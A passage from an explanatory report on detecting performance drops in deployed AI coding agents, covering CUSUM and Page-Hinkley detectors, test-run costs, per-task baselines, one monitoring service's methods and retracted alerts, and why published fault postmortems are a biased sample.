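ln(18,250) / 0.00326 ≈ 3,000 tasks,

or 60 days. As with the earlier charts, the formula is too pessimistic. With a threshold calibrated to 18,250 tasks, the average delay is about 980 tasks, or 20 days.

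A four-day fault of this size would affect only 200 test runs, and the calibrated chart would raise an alarm before the fault ended in only about one case in 20. The prompt change of April 2026 lasted exactly four days. Larger faults are easier to detect. A chart tuned to a ten-point drop would detect one in about five days on average, and a chart tuned to a 20-point drop would take less than two.

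### What more runs or per-task baselines would change

More runs per day shorten the delay almost in proportion. This table keeps the limit of one false alarm a year and the same four-point drop, assuming independent results:

| Test runs per day | Delay by the simple formula | Delay with a calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 days | 20 days |
| 500 | 7.4 days | 3.3 days |
| 5,000 | 21 hours | 11 hours |

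MarginLab's developer estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, 500 runs a day would cost $1,000 to $1,500. An outside tracker would struggle to pay for this, but a provider could. A company with thousands of live tasks a day already has enough runs to monitor, if it can score the results.

Per-task baselines need less data to detect a change. If the same 50 tasks run every day, differences in their difficulty don't add noise to the daily result, but a calculation based on the overall pass rate counts them as noise. Suppose the agent fails 25 of the tasks 10% of the time, ten of them 50% of the time and the other 15 tasks 90% of the time. The overall error rate is 42%, as before, but the standard deviation of the daily result is 4.9 points instead of the 7.0 calculated from the overall rate.

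A risk-adjusted CUSUM that takes this into account provides about twice as much evidence per run. If the odds of failure rise by the same factor on every task, bringing the overall error rate to 46%, it reduces the average detection delay from 20 days to about 12. A daily threshold of 13.8 points would be much stricter than intended for these tasks, giving far fewer false alarms than one in 20 days but missing more real drops.

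Separate baselines for each task also help when a fault affects only a few tasks. The monitoring site AI Stupid Level's page for *Claude Opus 5* compares the past week's pass rate on each coding task with the rate over the previous 21 days. Some of the weekly rates come from only three to six runs, so they can reveal only large changes.

### A sequential detector on live models

AI Stupid Level also runs sequential detectors on live models. Its *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use. Each applies the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, to a daily score between 0 and 1. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that routes customers' requests between models and ranks models with open alarms lower.

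The detector works as follows:

1. Keep a running mean of the daily scores since the last reset.
2. Each day, take the amount by which the new score falls short of that mean, subtract a tolerance of 0.01, and add the result to a running total.
3. For coding and reasoning, raise an alarm when the total has climbed more than 0.30 above its lowest point, then reset. For tool use, where scores are noisier, the climb must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs in a row.

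If a coding or reasoning score drops by five points, or 0.05, each day adds about 0.04 to the detector's running total, so an alarm should come after seven or eight days. In the company's simulations, the median delay was seven days when the daily scores had a standard deviation of three points. A three-point drop took 15 days to detect, and the detector missed 12% of such drops within the 30 days allowed. False alarms came about once every 4,400 days, but once every 180 days when the standard deviation was five points.

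The baseline is a running mean, so it also absorbs part of any slow decline. AI Stupid Level acknowledges that the detector will miss sustained drops of about two points or less and dips that last a single day.

To detect sudden failures, the company runs two small test problems every hour. Until September 13, 2026, this check reported an incident whenever the 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing for statistical significance. It also cut off answers at 500 tokens. The company has since retracted all 446 incidents the check had reported. The new version requires a fall of at least 12 points and a p-value below 0.01. When the company replayed old data with 22 artificial collapses from 100 to 50 points, the check detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

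The live record provides less evidence of how well the daily detector finds real declines. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) reports on 73 days of monitoring, which produced a combined 1,332 days of data across all the models. The detector raised seven alarms, or about one every ten days across the whole group. The company knew of four changes in the model versions that providers were serving, but linked none of them to a decline. Some of the seven alarms may have been correct, since providers do not announce every change. Because the record contains no confirmed decline, nobody can calculate what share of real declines the detector would catch. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reported that on November 8, 2026, none of the company's 75 detectors had raised an alarm.

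This detector would also have missed the April 2026 faults, because it tests models through their providers' public APIs, and Anthropic's API was working normally. MarginLab runs Claude Code itself, so its results could have reflected the lower default effort and the new prompt. They could have reflected the bug in resumed sessions only if a test left a session idle for an hour. Of these sources, only live traffic included all three faults.

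### Which failures become public

These cases are a biased sample of what goes wrong. A fault appears in a published account only if someone notices it, engineers find the cause and the company decides to write about it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. Faults that are small, brief, confined to a few customers or that make wrong answers more convincing are likely to go unnoticed.

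In its first weeks, the routing fault of August 2025 affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. It might have gone unidentified for much longer if an unrelated load-balancing change had not sent much more traffic to the wrong servers.

The published cases therefore cannot show how often agents deteriorate or which kinds of fault are most common. The AI Incident Database (2026) similarly warns that clusters of incidents in its collection partly reflect what its researchers chose to look into. The published cases also don't show that users detect faults better than automated monitors do. Users noticed these faults first, but a fault that a company's monitor catches within an hour rarely leads to a public postmortem.

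A company could use its own records to better estimate the share of harmful updates it misses. It could pick past updates at random, including those that nobody complained about, and test the agent before and after each one on the same large set of tasks. It could then calculate what share of the harmful updates had caused neither an alarm nor an investigation.
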